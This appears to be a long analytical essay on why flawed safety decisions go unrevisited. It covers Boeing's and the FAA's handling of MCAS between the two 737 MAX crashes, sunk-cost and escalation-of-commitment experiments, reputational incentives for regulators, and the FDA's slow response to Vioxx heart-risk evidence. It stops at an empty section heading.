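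Boeing briefed the FAA on the history of MCAS on 17 December. In its slides, Boeing acknowledged that engineers had identified false sensor data as a possible failure but had left it out of an analysis of single and multiple failures, based on "engineering judgment". They had completed that analysis before a 2016 redesign gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser, and had not repeated it afterwards. They had also treated repeated activation as no worse than a single one, but MCAS had activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing nevertheless concluded that it had not violated any process and that the design complied with the rules.

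The FAA had meanwhile asked Boeing to propose training for the revised software. Boeing replied on 30 January 2019 that pilots needed only written material, the lowest level of training. It wrote that its original rationale for leaving MCAS out of the manual and the training "remains valid", and that the MCAS-related differences between the MAX and its predecessor did not affect flight safety. That rationale concerned the original software, which Boeing's own board had classified as a safety issue 11 weeks earlier, even if, on the most charitable reading, Boeing now had the safer, revised software in mind.

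The FAA replied on 1 March that it would evaluate the proposal in simulators in Miami on 13 March, but warned Boeing that the software might not qualify for the lowest level. To qualify, a pilot who never reads the material, or forgets it, must still be able to fly safely.

Meanwhile, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had done its own review of MCAS. The draft, dated 8 February, found no non-compliance and listed some questionable assumptions as opportunities for improvement that required no corrective action. On 14 February, FAA officials including Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told two senior members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

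Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March. The next day the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from, and on 12 March it announced that it saw no basis for grounding the MAX. By then China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded it. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft laid over each other. Investigators in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day. *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA's testimony two months later, described the agency's response to both crashes as guided by facts and data.

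### How much risk the FAA's forecast implied

The FAA made its December forecast with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which the *TARAM Handbook* prescribes for calculating risk when a safety problem appears in aircraft already in service. The analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, with the emergency directive in force but MCAS unchanged. They also assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. They forecast more than 15 fatal accidents and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's estimated 30-year life.

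Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the unrounded forecast as 15.4 accidents. The original FAA form gives 2,920.9 deaths, or about 190 per accident, which is roughly a full aircraft and a few people on the ground. Sources disagree on the service life. The House committee's report puts it at 30 years, Marco Eagle puts it at about 45, and Newser's *FAA Analysis* (2019), summarising the Wall Street Journal, gives a range of 30 to 45. The death toll on the form does not show which figure is right, because the number of deaths per accident is the same either way.

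Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had this forecast. He knew of no other certified airliner with such a bad forecast. But the forecast of 15 accidents was for a fleet many times the size of the one then flying, over decades without a fix, while the decision in December concerned only the months until July.

A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years. Spreading 15.4 accidents evenly over them gives one per 9,350 aircraft-years. There were 387 MAX aircraft in service by March 2019, and in seven months they would accumulate about 226 aircraft-years. The expected number of accidents before the fix is therefore

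15.4 × 226 / 144,000 ≈ 0.024,

or about 1 chance in 40 of another crash. On these figures, the board's conclusion looks defensible. If each aircraft made 2,000 flights a year (an assumption, but a reasonable one for a short-haul airliner), the flaw would cause one fatal accident in about 19 million flights. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the previous 737 model's record as one fatal crash in 10 million flights. The flaw would then have made the MAX about half as dangerous again as its predecessor for seven months, which is unwelcome but not obviously a reason to ground it.

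However, the estimate depends on the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to recover from a false activation. In the simplest version of the calculation, the number of accidents is the number of false activations multiplied by the share of crews who fail to recover. To get 15.4 accidents, the analysts must have expected about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet. About 2.4 of those would occur in the seven months before the fix, so the FAA was in effect relying on the next two or three crews to recover.

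| Crews who fail to recover | Expected accidents in seven months (30-year life) | Chance of at least one accident | Expected accidents (45-year life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.024 | 2% | 0.016 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 21% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 70% | 0.8 |

The assumption about pilots can change the answer tenfold or more, while the uncertainty about service life changes it by a third. With the assumption about pilots at 1 in 10, the flaw alone would be more than five times as dangerous as all causes of fatal accidents to the previous model combined.

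The Lion Air crash was evidence about this assumption. The fault is ten times as likely to cause a crash if 1 crew in 10 fails to handle it as if 1 in 100 does. An assessor who had given the 1-in-10 rate a 5 per cent probability before the crash should therefore have raised that probability to about 34 per cent. Weighting the two rates by their updated probabilities gives about 0.1 expected accidents in seven months, four times the figure implied by the FAA's forecast.

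This probably overstates what one crash can show. Other crews might have met the same fault and recovered without anyone noticing. Ten such recoveries would cut the ratio from ten to about four. Later crews also had a directive to warn them, unlike the Lion Air pilots. But a pilot who has read about a fault may still be overwhelmed by it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's four-second assumption did not account for the effect of many simultaneous warnings. A 2016 doctoral study at the University of North Dakota concluded that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities.

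The calculation also treats every aircraft and every year as equally risky, and crews' chances of recovery as the same across airlines and phases of flight. It uses a constant fleet of 387 aircraft, although Boeing was delivering about 30 a month. If deliveries had continued at that rate, the average over the seven months would have been close to 387. Whatever the effect of these simplifications, the conclusion would not hold if the figure for pilots was badly wrong.

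A simulator trial could have tested that figure. A trial with 30 ordinary airline crews has a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure if 1 crew in 10 fails, and a 26 per cent chance if only 1 in 100 fails. A trial of this size could not have confirmed the FAA's figure, but it would probably have exposed a serious error within weeks.

### Four ways to absorb a challenge

People explain away contradicting evidence when they accept that something has happened but interpret it in a way that doesn't change the accepted conclusion. Boeing and the FAA did this in four ways, each of which can be legitimate in other circumstances.

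Blaming the operator means attributing a failure to a system's users when the safety case depends on those users succeeding. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing and the FAA overemphasised the Lion Air pilots' role in the crash and played down the role of the design. Most accidents have several causes, and the committee accepts that pilots' actions are often among them. But Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the pilot was part of the system. Bahrami told the committee's staff that the reliance on a single sensor had raised no serious red flags for him because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. If so, a trained crew's failure to intervene is a failure of the system and is evidence against the assumption that pilots would intervene. Blaming the crew would be more reasonable if they had done something that the safety case never relied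 on them to avoid.

Calling an event a one-off means treating it as no guide to the future. The Ministry of Defence did this when it called the Nimrod's ruptured duct an isolated incident. Some events are isolated, such as a mechanic fitting one part badly. The Lion Air sensor fault might have been one of these, but every MAX had software that would respond to a bad sensor in the same way. FAA officials called the crash a one-off in February, ten weeks after their own analysts had forecast 15 more accidents without a redesign.

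Boeing, in its December presentation, and the FAA, in its February draft, both responded to a question about safety by finding that Boeing had complied with the rules. Compliance matters when deciding on penalties, but a compliant aircraft could still crash again if the rules had not anticipated the failure. Boeing's slides listed several analyses that would have helped assess that risk but that nobody had done, and said that the rules had not required them. A careful reader could have taken the same list as a reason to do the analyses. The House committee thought that if the MAX was compliant, the rules were at fault.

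The directive is an example of treating an interim measure as a remedy, which means relying on a temporary step without checking how much it reduces the danger. Unlike the ministry's restrictions after the Nimrod crash, the FAA's directive removed no source of danger from the aircraft. It reminded pilots to do what the original certification had already assumed they would do, so if that assumption was wrong, the directive was likely to be weak too. The FAA never claimed the directive was permanent, but the expected date of the real fix slipped from about January to July, and between the two crashes Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the old software.

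These explanations also supported one another. If the Lion Air crew was mostly to blame, the crash was more plausibly a one-off, and a reminder to pilots looked like an adequate response. The finding of compliance made it easier not to re-examine the original assumption about pilots, even though the crash had put it in doubt.

### Locked in or reopened too slowly

The FAA had a better defence than the forecast of 15 crashes suggests. Dickson told the December hearing that "immediate aggressive action was being taken", referring to the directive (Aerospace America, 2019). He also said the forecast was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis had agreed with the FAA's. In the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, an FAA representative added that such analyses often overstate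 the danger. If a regulator grounded a fleet after every alarming forecast, it would ground many aircraft that were safe enough to fly while engineers worked on a repair.

Dickson also argued that the FAA did not yet know the root cause of the Lion Air crash. Indonesian investigators did take a year to publish their final report, but Dickson's written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure weaken his argument. In them, he confirmed that the FAA had decided by the time of the directive that MCAS needed a design change. The agency therefore knew enough to require a new design, and uncertainty about the cause did not reduce the risk of flying with the old one.

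The design of MCAS could therefore still be changed. The FAA reopened it within days and Boeing started on new software, though the work took much longer than Boeing had predicted. But the FAA still allowed the aircraft to fly with the old software in the meantime, and that permission rested on the assumption about pilots.

The review board considered the permission on 11 December and could have recommended a grounding or stronger measures. But the analysts had taken the 1 in 100 figure as given in their calculation, which made the interim risk almost certain to look low. The review could therefore hardly have done anything but confirm the old conclusion unless somebody questioned that figure. It is also unclear who in the FAA's leadership saw the forecast. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details.

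In December 2018, a fair judge could reasonably have decided against grounding the MAX. The second crash does not prove that decision wrong, because even if 1 crew in 10 failed, seven months without another accident was the more likely outcome. But checking the assumption about pilots in a simulator was a much smaller step than grounding the aircraft. A trial would have cost little compared with another crash, and a 34 per cent chance that the risk estimate was wrong by a factor of ten seems more than enough to justify the trial. The assumption was therefore locked in, because it was not reopened even though the evidence had passed the threshold for doing so.

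The charge is stronger against Boeing than against the FAA, because Boeing had the test pilot's 2012 simulator result and its board's finding of 15 November. But not everyone at Boeing knew of this evidence. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme until 2017, told the committee that he learned of the simulator result only in 2020. Some of the people defending the original rationale in January 2019 may not have known of it either. If so, part of what looks like lock-in was ignorance of the contradicting evidence.

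The FAA's failure is closer to a slow and partial reopening of the safety case. It acted on the software, treated the assumption about pilots as settled, and waited for data linking the second crash to the first before it grounded the fleet. It had forecast only about a 1 per cent chance of another MCAS crash between early December and 10 March, so a second crash of the same new model shortly after take-off was reason to doubt the forecast even before anyone had compared the flight paths. The FAA later conceded that the response times assumed in certification did not reflect the full range of pilots' experience worldwide.

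## Sunk costs and commitment to an earlier decision

In January 2019, after its own safety board had classified MCAS as a safety issue, Boeing was still defending its decision to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. People often explain this kind of persistence by sunk cost, saying that Boeing had put too much into the MAX to reconsider. Only money already spent is irrelevant to a rational choice, but people also use "sunk cost" for the future cost of changing course and for a person's commitment to an earlier judgement.

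### Past spending, future costs and commitment

Money already spent is gone whichever option people choose, but they often find it hard to ignore. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives the example of two friends with tickets to a football game, one who won his ticket and one who paid 12 dollars for his. When a blizzard begins, the friend who won his ticket wants to stay at home, but the one who paid insists on going so as not to waste the money. Past spending on tests is slightly different, because the test results still count as evidence.

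Unlike money already spent, the future cost of changing course should count in the decision. It includes retrofits, idle plant and broken contracts, and often rises with past spending. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents could challenge their licences. The executive reasoned that by then the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and no sane person would stop it.

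This reasoning can be rational, although Arkes and Blumer call it irrational. Suppose a plant costs 2.5 billion dollars to build and will be worth 2 billion when finished. The builders should not start it, but once they have spent 2 billion, they should finish it, because another 500 million buys a plant worth 2 billion. The past spending matters only because it has reduced what remains to be paid. If a newly discovered safety flaw then cuts the value of the finished plant to 300 million, they should stop despite the 2 billion already spent, because finishing would cost more than the plant is worth.

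People can be committed to an earlier judgement without having spent anything on it. An engineer who once concluded that a system was safe may read later evidence more favourably than a newcomer would. Some deference to the earlier judgement is reasonable, since the engineer may know things the newcomer doesn't. It becomes a bias when the judgement gets more weight than the reasons behind it deserve. Someone who privately sees the mistake but keeps quiet to protect their reputation has a different motive, which is to avoid future harm to themselves.

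The remedy depends on why a company resists reopening a case. A company that resists because of past spending needs better reasoning, while one that faces a huge retrofit bill may need a cheaper repair or a different contract. If the reason is commitment to the earlier decision, giving the review to someone else might help.

### Experiments on money already spent

In their best-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked college students to imagine running an airline company with a 10-million-dollar project to build a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a faster and far more economical plane that was also invisible to radar. Of 48 students, 41 (85 per cent) would have spent the last tenth of the money. Another 60 students considered a proposal to spend 1 million dollars on starting such a plane when the rival's was already on the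 market, and only 10 (17 per cent) agreed.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending, because another million would get the first group a 10-million-dollar plane and the second group a plane that cost 1 million in total. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran a version in which the new plane would cost 10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But that version also made the future cost ten times higher. Isolating the effect would require offering a 10-million-dollar plane for 1 million with nothing already spent, and no version did that. The rival's plane was better in every version, so finishing the project still looks like a mistake, but some of the students may have chosen to finish because they thought the last step was cheap.

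Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those with money already in the project gave an average estimate of 41 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the others. This result may matter more for safety cases than the choice itself, because it suggests that past investment can distort people's estimates of the odds. A seven-point error would not have mattered in the faulty valve example, but it could keep a case closed when the evidence was only just strong enough to reopen it.

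Another experiment resembles the decision to pay for a second safety review. Students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for 10,000 dollars. The press was 50 per cent faster than their current one and cost half as much to run. When they had just spent 200,000 dollars on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77 per cent) chose to buy it. When they had just spent that much on a new press, 43 of 81 (53 per cent) did. Arkes and Blumer think people avoid purchases that make an earlier one look wasteful. If so, an organisation that has just paid for a safety analysis, as the Ministry of Defence had when the Nimrod safety case was finished, might be especially reluctant to commission another.

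Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, is one proposed explanation for the sunk cost effect. In the theory, a further loss hurts less when someone has already lost a lot, and a certain loss is especially unpleasant. Withdrawing an approval makes a loss certain, while leaving it in place offers some chance that nothing will go wrong.

These decisions were all imaginary, but Arkes and Blumer ran a field experiment with real money. They sold theatre season tickets at randomly assigned prices, either the full 15 dollars or 2 or 7 dollars less. Over the first half of the season, people who paid the full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. The final sample had only 54 people, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the influence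 of a payment may fade within months, while an accepted safety case can remain in force for decades.

Later research has found the effect repeatedly, but not in every study. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence for it. They also describe studies that found no effect, including a large field experiment in Zambia in which the price households paid for a water purifier did not affect how much they used it. They note that some researchers think studies have often confused the sunk-cost effect with a desire to complete nearly finished projects.

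Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Only 23 per cent refused, and the general tendency to overvalue what one already owns explained about a third of the sunk cost effect. The evidence for a similar effect from mental effort, which is much of the work in a safety case, is weaker still. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that people stick with a choice because they have thought hard about it.

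### Experiments on responsibility for a failing choice

Much of this research began with Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on commitment to a decision. Participants imagined being a company's finance chief and gave 10 million dollars to one of two product divisions. They then saw five years of results and divided another 20 million between the divisions as they liked. For half of them, the chosen division had done badly while the other had recovered. To vary responsibility, Staw told some participants that somebody else had already made the first choice. Those who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it far more of the new money than those who had inherited it.

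Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50 per cent more than Staw had used. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, and who had chosen it first made no detectable difference. However, Staw had asked the responsible participants to write a brief justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this out because they thought it might affect memory as well as commitment. If writing a justification commits people to a decision, the omission could explain why they did not reproduce Staw's result. Staw's version would then also be closer to preparing a safety case, which involves writing long justifications.

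Other replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists the failed Polish replication and a 2022 replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. Responsibility probably does make some people persist, but the effect seems to depend on conditions that nobody has identified. Roth and colleagues, citing a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, say that sunk cost is only one of many factors that contribute to such persistence.

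The most useful experiments for safety cases let people look for more information before deciding. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four. In the three that tested how people search, participants responsible for a failing choice were no more likely than others to seek out information in its favour. But in the two that tested how people judge information, the responsible participants rated it more favourably when it supported further investment, which accounted for part of their greater willingness to invest.

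Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily see whether they are reading both sides, so they take care to appear open-minded. Biased judgement is harder to notice. People examine unwelcome information more closely, and so find more weaknesses in it. An engineer who finds three flaws in a worrying test result and none in a reassuring one may honestly believe that the worrying test was worse. If this happens in industry, a duty to collect service data will not be enough, because the people who accepted the case may collect all the data and still misjudge what they show.

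### When persistence is reasonable

Bowen objected in 1987 that persisting in situations like Staw's need not be an error, because the feedback is ambiguous. Results are worse than hoped, but not bad enough to make withdrawal the obvious choice. Five poor years may mean that a division is hopeless or that it needs more money. Waiting sometimes improves the prospects. Arkes and Blumer discuss Northcraft and Wolf's argument about someone at a bus stop, where each minute of waiting makes it more likely that the bus will come soon.

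This objection is hard to dismiss because researchers usually cannot say how much money the failing project should receive. As Schultze and colleagues explain, they instead compare people who made the first decision with people who did not. The comparison can show that responsibility changes behaviour, but not that the newcomers are right. In a laboratory, both groups have the same information, so the difference cannot come from one group knowing more. In industry, the people who made the first decision may know more than the newcomers. For example, a reactor's designers may dismiss an alarming measurement because they know that the sensor behaves oddly at low temperatures.

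To tell bias from judgement, an organisation could give the same file to competent people who took no part in the acceptance. If they would reopen the case and the original team would not, the team should be able to name the fact that the outsiders lack. If it cannot, commitment to the earlier decision becomes the more likely explanation. The organisation could also check whether people applied the same standard to reassuring and unfavourable evidence. The ministry accepted 25 years without a fault as reassurance about the Nimrod's ducts, but called the first rupture an isolated incident. A team could also write down in advance which test result would change its mind. If it then sees that result and demands stronger evidence, it needs a good reason.

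The experiments provide little evidence of how common such bias is among regulators. Arkes and Blumer gave all their questionnaires to college students, and Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect is particularly strong among students and the young. A regulator works in a familiar field, often in a group, and has months to decide. In one of the studies Roth and colleagues review, people familiar with the type of decision showed no sunk-cost effect. In another, accountants and business students were less prone to it than psychology students. Yet bank employees still showed the effect when asked about a holiday they had paid for, and across all the studies, economic training did not reliably reduce it.

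Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester tested professionals more directly, in two experiments with innovation managers. They distinguished persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too early, and found that the two mistakes had different effects on how the managers treated the next project. Product development is closer to safety regulation than an imaginary ski trip is, but the managers were not making safety decisions such as whether to ground a fleet. Laboratory results could also understate the problem, since students have no career at stake and have not signed their names to a decision.

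### Confirmation bias in safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases on psychological grounds. She worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or credit evidence that supports what people already believe. If engineers produce a case by gathering support for a conclusion, they may overlook the evidence against it before the case is accepted and have a long written argument to defend afterwards.

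Spelled out, the objection needs four premises:

1. People who are trying to establish a conclusion judge supporting evidence more kindly than contrary evidence.
2. Writing a safety case puts engineers in this position, because their task is to show that the system is safe.
3. Reviewers do not correct the resulting bias, partly because they rely on evidence that the authors selected.
4. Engineers would do better with a method that starts by asking how the system could cause an accident.

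There is good evidence for biased judgement in general, including work by Schultze and colleagues, but their participants had chosen the failing option themselves. A consultant hired to write a safety case may feel no attachment to the design, while the company that chose it and pays the consultant probably does. So the bias may come more from who commissions the safety case than from the document's format.

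Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but reject some other criticisms. They call it a false premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. The early researchers wanted the case to develop with the system, so that engineers could still change the design if they found a gap in the argument. This reply is fair where companies actually work that way. The Nimrod team did not, since the aircraft had been flying for decades before anyone wrote its safety case. A drawback of starting early is that the people writing the case have longer to become attached to their argument.

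Advocates have also developed tools that could help reviewers. Habli and colleagues list notations for recording arguments on both sides, review procedures aimed at known fallacies, and ways to estimate how confident a reader should be in each claim. They say practice may differ considerably from what researchers propose. On the Nimrod, review failed for a simpler reason. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading the reports.

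The objection is weakest where it compares safety cases with other methods. Habli and colleagues argue that the useful question is where and how a safety case regime works better than the alternatives. The main review they found relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Boeing had no safety case to defend for the 737 MAX and still left its assumption about pilots unexamined, so removing the safety case does not remove the problem.

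A small experiment could test the objection more directly. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same design file with a hidden flaw, then ask one group to argue that the system is safe and the other to find ways it could fail. After reaching a conclusion, both groups would receive a test result pointing to the flaw. If the first group were less likely to change its mind, the safety case format would itself be contributing to lock-in. Habli and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on the system and the setting, and that no company is likely to pay for a full-scale comparison.

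### Boeing's promise about simulator training

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes avoiding this training as a design objective of the aircraft. Under a contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe the airline 1 million dollars for each aircraft if pilots did need simulator training.

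The payment was a future cost, although it looks like a commitment from the past. Boeing had not yet paid it and could avoid it as long as the regulator did not require simulators, so a rational company would take it into account. It was hardly a cost to society as a whole, because Southwest would gain whatever Boeing lost. The simulator sessions would have taken time and money, but the contract made them look far more expensive to Boeing than they were to the public.

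Suppose, for illustration, that the contract covered 250 aircraft, that another crash would cost Boeing 10 billion dollars, and that simulator training would prevent half of such crashes. On the FAA's assumption about pilots, the expected number of crashes before the software fix was about 0.024, so training would save Boeing 120 million dollars on average. That is less than the 250 million Boeing would owe Southwest. If Boeing had updated the assumption after the Lion Air crash and expected about 0.1 crashes, training would have saved it 500 million on average. On these figures, the contract can explain Boeing's resistance only if Boeing still believed the lower estimate.

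A sunk-cost explanation therefore only has to explain why Boeing would have believed that estimate. The money already spent on developing the MAX gave it no reason to. Commitment to the original judgement might have, if the people who had decided that pilots would cope then interpreted the crash data in light of that decision. But with 250 million dollars at stake, Boeing could also have persuaded itself of the convenient answer without any such commitment. Its January 2019 letter to the FAA cannot settle the question, because it was partly a negotiating position. Private estimates from the same weeks would be better evidence, especially if engineers who had worked on the original certification were more optimistic than colleagues who had not.

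Staff changes at Boeing provide a weak test of whether personal responsibility was the main obstacle to reconsidering the MAX's training. Michael Teal stopped being the MAX's chief engineer in March 2017, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, left that post in April 2018. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, left Boeing for Southwest the same year. If personal responsibility had been the main obstacle, their departures should have made reconsideration easier, yet Boeing still held to its position in January 2019 and recommended simulator training only in January 2020. By then the evidence was much stronger and the grounding of the fleet had made refusal far more expensive, but the development money was just as irrecoverable as before.

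People can also feel committed to a decision someone else made, though. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar project as another company's, 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish it, compared with 2 of 37 who would have started it. Boeing's new managers might have felt bound by their predecessors' judgement too. But the contract with Southwest applied to whoever held the job, so it explains their position even if they felt no loyalty to the original decision.

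## Reputation: what it costs to admit that an acceptance was wrong

An assessor may privately conclude that an accepted safety case is wrong and still not reopen it. Outsiders can rarely judge a safety case themselves, but they can see when the people who accepted it change their minds, which suggests that those people missed something the first time.

### What a change of mind reveals

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who adjusts an investment as information arrives. Good managers receive more accurate information than bad ones, and outsiders judge managers by how they act on it. Early on, a manager overreacts to new information to look like a good manager, who would have reason to trust it. Later, the manager changes the investment too little, because a large change would suggest that the earlier information was poor. The manager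 does this despite understanding the evidence and having no attachment to the original decision. If safety assessors behave the same way, they will be too confident when they accept a case and too reluctant to revise it later.

A simpler example shows why assessors are reluctant to admit mistakes. Suppose that 100 skilled assessors and 100 ordinary ones have each accepted a safety case, and that 5 of the skilled and 30 of the ordinary assessors were wrong. If one of these 35 admits her mistake, outsiders should put the chance that she is skilled at 5 in 35, or 14 per cent. If she stays silent, they cannot tell her apart from the assessors who were right. They would then put the chance at 58 per cent if they expected everyone who was wrong to own up, and at 50 per cent if they expected nobody to. Her reputation is therefore better if she stays silent, by 43 percentage points in the first case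 and 36 in the second.

This changes if the mistake may come out anyway. Suppose outsiders would be certain that anyone caught hiding a mistake was unskilled. Silence is then better for her reputation than admitting the mistake only if the chance of exposure is below about three in four. Without that extra penalty for hiding it, she would lose nothing by waiting.

Admitting a mistake also does less damage to an assessor's reputation when the original judgement was hard enough that skilled assessors often get it wrong. If 25 of the skilled assessors had been wrong instead of 5, an assessor who admitted a mistake would still have a 45 per cent chance of being skilled, a drop of only about 5 or 6 points.

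The reputational explanation depends on outsiders knowing less than the person who decides. If they had seen the same test results, they could tell whether a change of mind was sensible. *The role of information asymmetry in escalation phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which this difference in knowledge played a key role in whether people persisted with past choices. Publishing the evidence might therefore help when an assessor is worried about reputation, though it would help less when the assessor sincerely misreads the evidence.

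### Why regulators guard their reputations

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has given the best-known account of how reputation shapes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He argues that the agency's power over drug companies rests largely on what doctors, companies, courts and Congress think of its competence. Much of that reputation comes from the early 1960s, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Carpenter assumes that a regulator cannot recover the reputation it loses by approving a dangerous drug. If so, the FDA has good reason to be careful before it approves a drug, and a reason afterwards not to be the one to announce that the approval was a mistake.

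Moshe Maor's *Organizational Reputations and the Observability of Public Warnings in 10 Pharmaceutical Markets* (2011) disputes that assumption. Maor examined media coverage of drug regulators' errors in ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, between 1975 and 2004. Coverage was lowest where the regulator was known for scientific expertise in evaluating drugs before approval, or followed the decisions of a regulator that was. It was highest where the media saw the regulator as a guarantor of public safety. Some regulators can therefore admit errors with little publicity, while those that have promised the public safety, as Japan's nuclear regulators did, risk more. But news coverage is an indirect measure of lost reputation, since doctors and legislators may lose confidence in an agency even if its errors go unreported.

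*The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999, found evidence that a good reputation can hurt a manufacturer when a defect appears, because buyers had expected better. A respected manufacturer may therefore privately require stronger evidence than a mediocre one before reopening a safety case.

### Vioxx, from approval to withdrawal

Merck's painkiller Vioxx was a COX-2 inhibitor, one of a new class of drugs developed to treat arthritis without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. The FDA relies on a company's evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so a drug approval serves a similar purpose to a safety case, though it is not formally one.

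The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, testified for it at a later Senate hearing that the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). But the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that only 371 patients on one of the usual doses and 381 on the other had taken the drug for a year or more. An FDA reviewer had also recorded a theoretical concern about heart attacks and written that only a larger database could settle it.

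In Merck's VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis received either naproxen, an older painkiller, or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, at least twice the dose most users took. Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the digestive tract, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a later review. But 0.5 per cent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of the naproxen patients, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

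Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. For that alone to explain the fivefold difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and naproxen, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five. A Stanford physician told the Senate Finance Committee that aspirin prevents between 20 and 35 per cent. The fivefold difference was based on only about 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen, so chance may have exaggerated it, and the true ratio could have been as low as 1.7. Even then, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40 per cent. Merck's explanation could account for part of the result, but it was a poor reason to regard Vioxx as safe.

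Merck finished the trial in March 2000 and gave the FDA the results in June, according to Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired the hearing. The FDA's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001. The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the results. The new label described the heart attacks under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings", and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose. The FDA safety scientist David Graham thought the agency should have banned that dose. He said in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed it.

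There were reasons to doubt that the result applied to ordinary doses. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that a three-month study of about 6,000 patients on a lower dose had found very few heart problems, and that two trials in elderly patients had shown no added risk compared with a placebo. This evidence was a stronger reason to keep the drug on the market in 2001 than to delay a warning, which would have done patients very little harm if the concern had proved false. Psaty estimated that treating 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR for a year would prevent 24 digestive complications, about 8 of them serious, and cause 6 extra heart attacks. Many patients would have wanted to know that, especially those who already had heart disease, whom the trial had largely excluded.

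Kweder conceded that the label change took "much longer than usual", which is several months at most. A simpler possible reason than reputation is that the FDA could not then dictate a label's wording. Kweder told another Senate committee that the agency had spent more than a year negotiating this one with Merck, as reported in The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*. The FDA had also sent Merck a warning letter that called its assurances about heart safety "simply incomprehensible". An agency trying to hide a mistaken approval would hardly have sent that letter, so the slow label change is weak evidence that reputation kept the case closed.

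In September 2004, another Merck trial, APPROVe, removed the doubt about ordinary doses. It tested whether 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day could prevent colon polyps, and found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke compared with a placebo. The difference appeared after 18 months. This time it could not be explained by the comparison drug protecting the heart, because a placebo has no such effect. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September, without an order from the FDA. Graham estimated from the two Merck trials that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Kweder objected that such figures depend on the assumptions of a mathematical model.

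### The office that approved the drug and judged the evidence against it

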